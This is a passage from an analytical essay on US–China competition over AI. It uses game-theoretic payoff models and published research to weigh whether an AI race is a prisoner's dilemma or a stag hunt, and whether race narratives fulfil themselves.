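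For example, suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, so the extra prize is 0.25 × 8, or 2. With a cost of 3, each country gets 6 if both go slowly, 5 if it accelerates alone, 3 if both accelerate, and 1 if only its rival does. Going slowly is better when the chance that the rival accelerates is below one third, as in the first game above. With a cost of 1, accelerating is always better, as in the second game.

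Governments can also tolerate more suspicion of each other when the potential harm (*c*) is greater. If *c* is 10, a government should go slowly even when it sees a 79% chance that its rival is accelerating. Persuading both governments that AI is dangerous could therefore do more to prevent a race than persuading each that the other is friendly.

Abraham and colleagues also studied a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems far away and when normal development brings greater benefits in the meantime, so forecasts that AGI will arrive soon should make restraint harder. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if the country making it can detect cheating.

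The model assumes that both governments have the same information and see the same risks and rewards, so it can't account for a badly translated plan or an exaggerated summary. The paper also lists other possibilities that the model leaves out. A country that comes second might benefit from the leader's work, and China may care more about spreading AI than about building it first, in which case the two countries would have different goals.

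Both models also have a finish line, while most national leadership goals are about industry, research and everyday use, where several countries can do well at once. This is why scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The models are most useful for the narrower contest over general AI, which the plans of 2017 and 2026 hardly mention.

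### Why other models disagree

Researchers who model the race get different results mostly because they make different assumptions about what governments want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A pause always weakens such a country relative to its rival, so it cuts safety work to a minimum. This conclusion is unsurprising because the formula has no term for a disaster.

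*Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes in the same order as the first game above, with mutual restraint best, then racing alone, then a mutual race, and finally restraint while the rival races. It concludes that cooperation is strategically viable. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also finds that dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

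*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely disaster must be for the race to be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If losing control of AI is nine times as bad as winning is good, the winner's chance of losing control must be more than 10%. A commenter objected that a leader might value winning far more than this assumes, for instance because AI could greatly extend their own life. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the threshold would rise to 50%.

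In the post, the threshold between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival. But when fear of losing is greater, less suspicion is enough to end restraint, as the example with −4 showed.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that the two countries are equal. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and vary both the gap between the countries and the harm from losing control. Both countries are most likely to race when they are nearly equal. If the harm is great enough, both pause without needing to trust each other.

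Roussel and colleagues also find a lopsided case, in which the leading country pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. An American official could reasonably worry about this. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is rising and that a stable pause is becoming more plausible. Two of them have a stake in that conclusion because they work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe.

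### Whether the race narrative fulfils itself

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning about race talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). The paper is dated November 2017, the month of Schmidt's speech about the Chinese plan. They considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration. They also wrote that the narrative "reflects real shifts in strategy", and gave China's leadership goals as an example.

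Others have repeated the warning. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that each country was in greater danger from everyone rushing to deploy unsafe systems because they believed in a race than from falling behind. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* adds that China might act pre-emptively if it took talk of Western AI domination seriously. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

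American officials have since made the kind of argument that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the armed forces that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. His statement doesn't show that he would have been more cautious without the idea of a race.

The claim that the narrative fulfils itself depends on a chain of events in which each caused the next. China published its plan in 2017, Americans became alarmed, Washington restricted chip exports to China in 2022, and China then tried harder to make its own chips. The evidence for the first link, that the plan alarmed Americans, is good because Schmidt, Work and many others cited the plan.

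The second link is much weaker. The 2030 goal takes up one sentence of the chip rule, and officials gave other reasons at greater length. In its public briefing on the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said it had long controlled exports to China for national security reasons. An official on a public call that week said the rules should help the United States keep as large a lead in technology as possible, according to AJOT's *Biden’s chip export controls designed to give US an advantage, official says*. America's own leadership goal was therefore probably a more direct cause of the controls than China's.

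The controls explain much of the pace of China's push for self-reliance, but not its origin. China had a national chip fund and the Made in China 2025 targets years before the controls. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) reports that a state-funded company was making advanced chips by 2022. The controls gave Beijing a stronger reason to continue and gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

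The narrative has partly come true. Americans who feared a China that could do without American technology have helped to produce one, but as far as public evidence shows, fears of a state race to general AI haven't led to such a race. Rendall and colleagues think that could change, because China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

Three other causes could have produced much of the same competition, most obviously technical progress. AlphaGo alarmed Chinese officials before China had a plan. ChatGPT came out seven weeks after the chip controls, and the spending that followed owed more to its success than to any government's goal. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release showed competitors that the method worked. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. Chinese engineers would surely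 have copied o1 even if no politician had mentioned a race.

AI companies compete within countries as well as between them. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built it. These companies wanted customers and prestige, and most would have raced each other even if China had no AI industry.

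The effect of the race narrative is hardest to separate from that of the wider rivalry between the United States and China. Washington restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers in 2015, two years before China's AI plan, and the countries also quarrel over Taiwan and trade. That rivalry makes each government more likely to restrict technology and to believe in a race, so restrictions and the belief would appear together even if the belief had no effect.

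The race narrative probably matters most when a government could easily have chosen differently, as in Beijing's response to Nvidia's H20 after Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. It probably matters less to the pace of model development, because engineers and investors had many other reasons to hurry.

In a stag hunt, a false story about a race can cause a real one, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the countries race with or without the story. People who blame the narrative and people who call it realistic therefore often disagree about the payoffs, even when they agree about what China has said, which helps to explain why their dispute is so hard to settle.

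### The danger of ignoring a real competitor

People who favour racing reply that restraint can also be disastrous. Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer, claims that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, says a unilateral pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

The first game supports part of this reply. If there is a 20% chance that the rival is racing, holding back is better on average, but one time in five it leads to the worst outcome, a payoff of 0. A government can't treat that as a small error when its country's safety depends on the rival's restraint.

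The philosophy teacher's post quotes a further argument from the writer Hunter Ash. A country can hold back from using its nuclear weapons and still retaliate if attacked, but a country that never builds AGI may have no way to respond to a rival that does, because it can't quickly build its own after the rival succeeds. The argument is strong if the first AGI gives a decisive advantage and much weaker if others can catch up within months, as Chinese developers have done so far.

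Experts on international security disagree about the effects of an AI race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best argument for combining speed with safety. He argues that the leading country can use part of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues quote his view that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", but object that he assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. He also assumes that the government in charge would want to use the lead for safety.

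That second assumption has had one partial test. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Donald Trump and Mike Johnson treated the American lead as a reason not to slow down. Aschenbrenner was writing about a later and more dangerous stage, when AI is rapidly improving itself. Politicians might be more cautious then, but they would also have more to lose by stopping.
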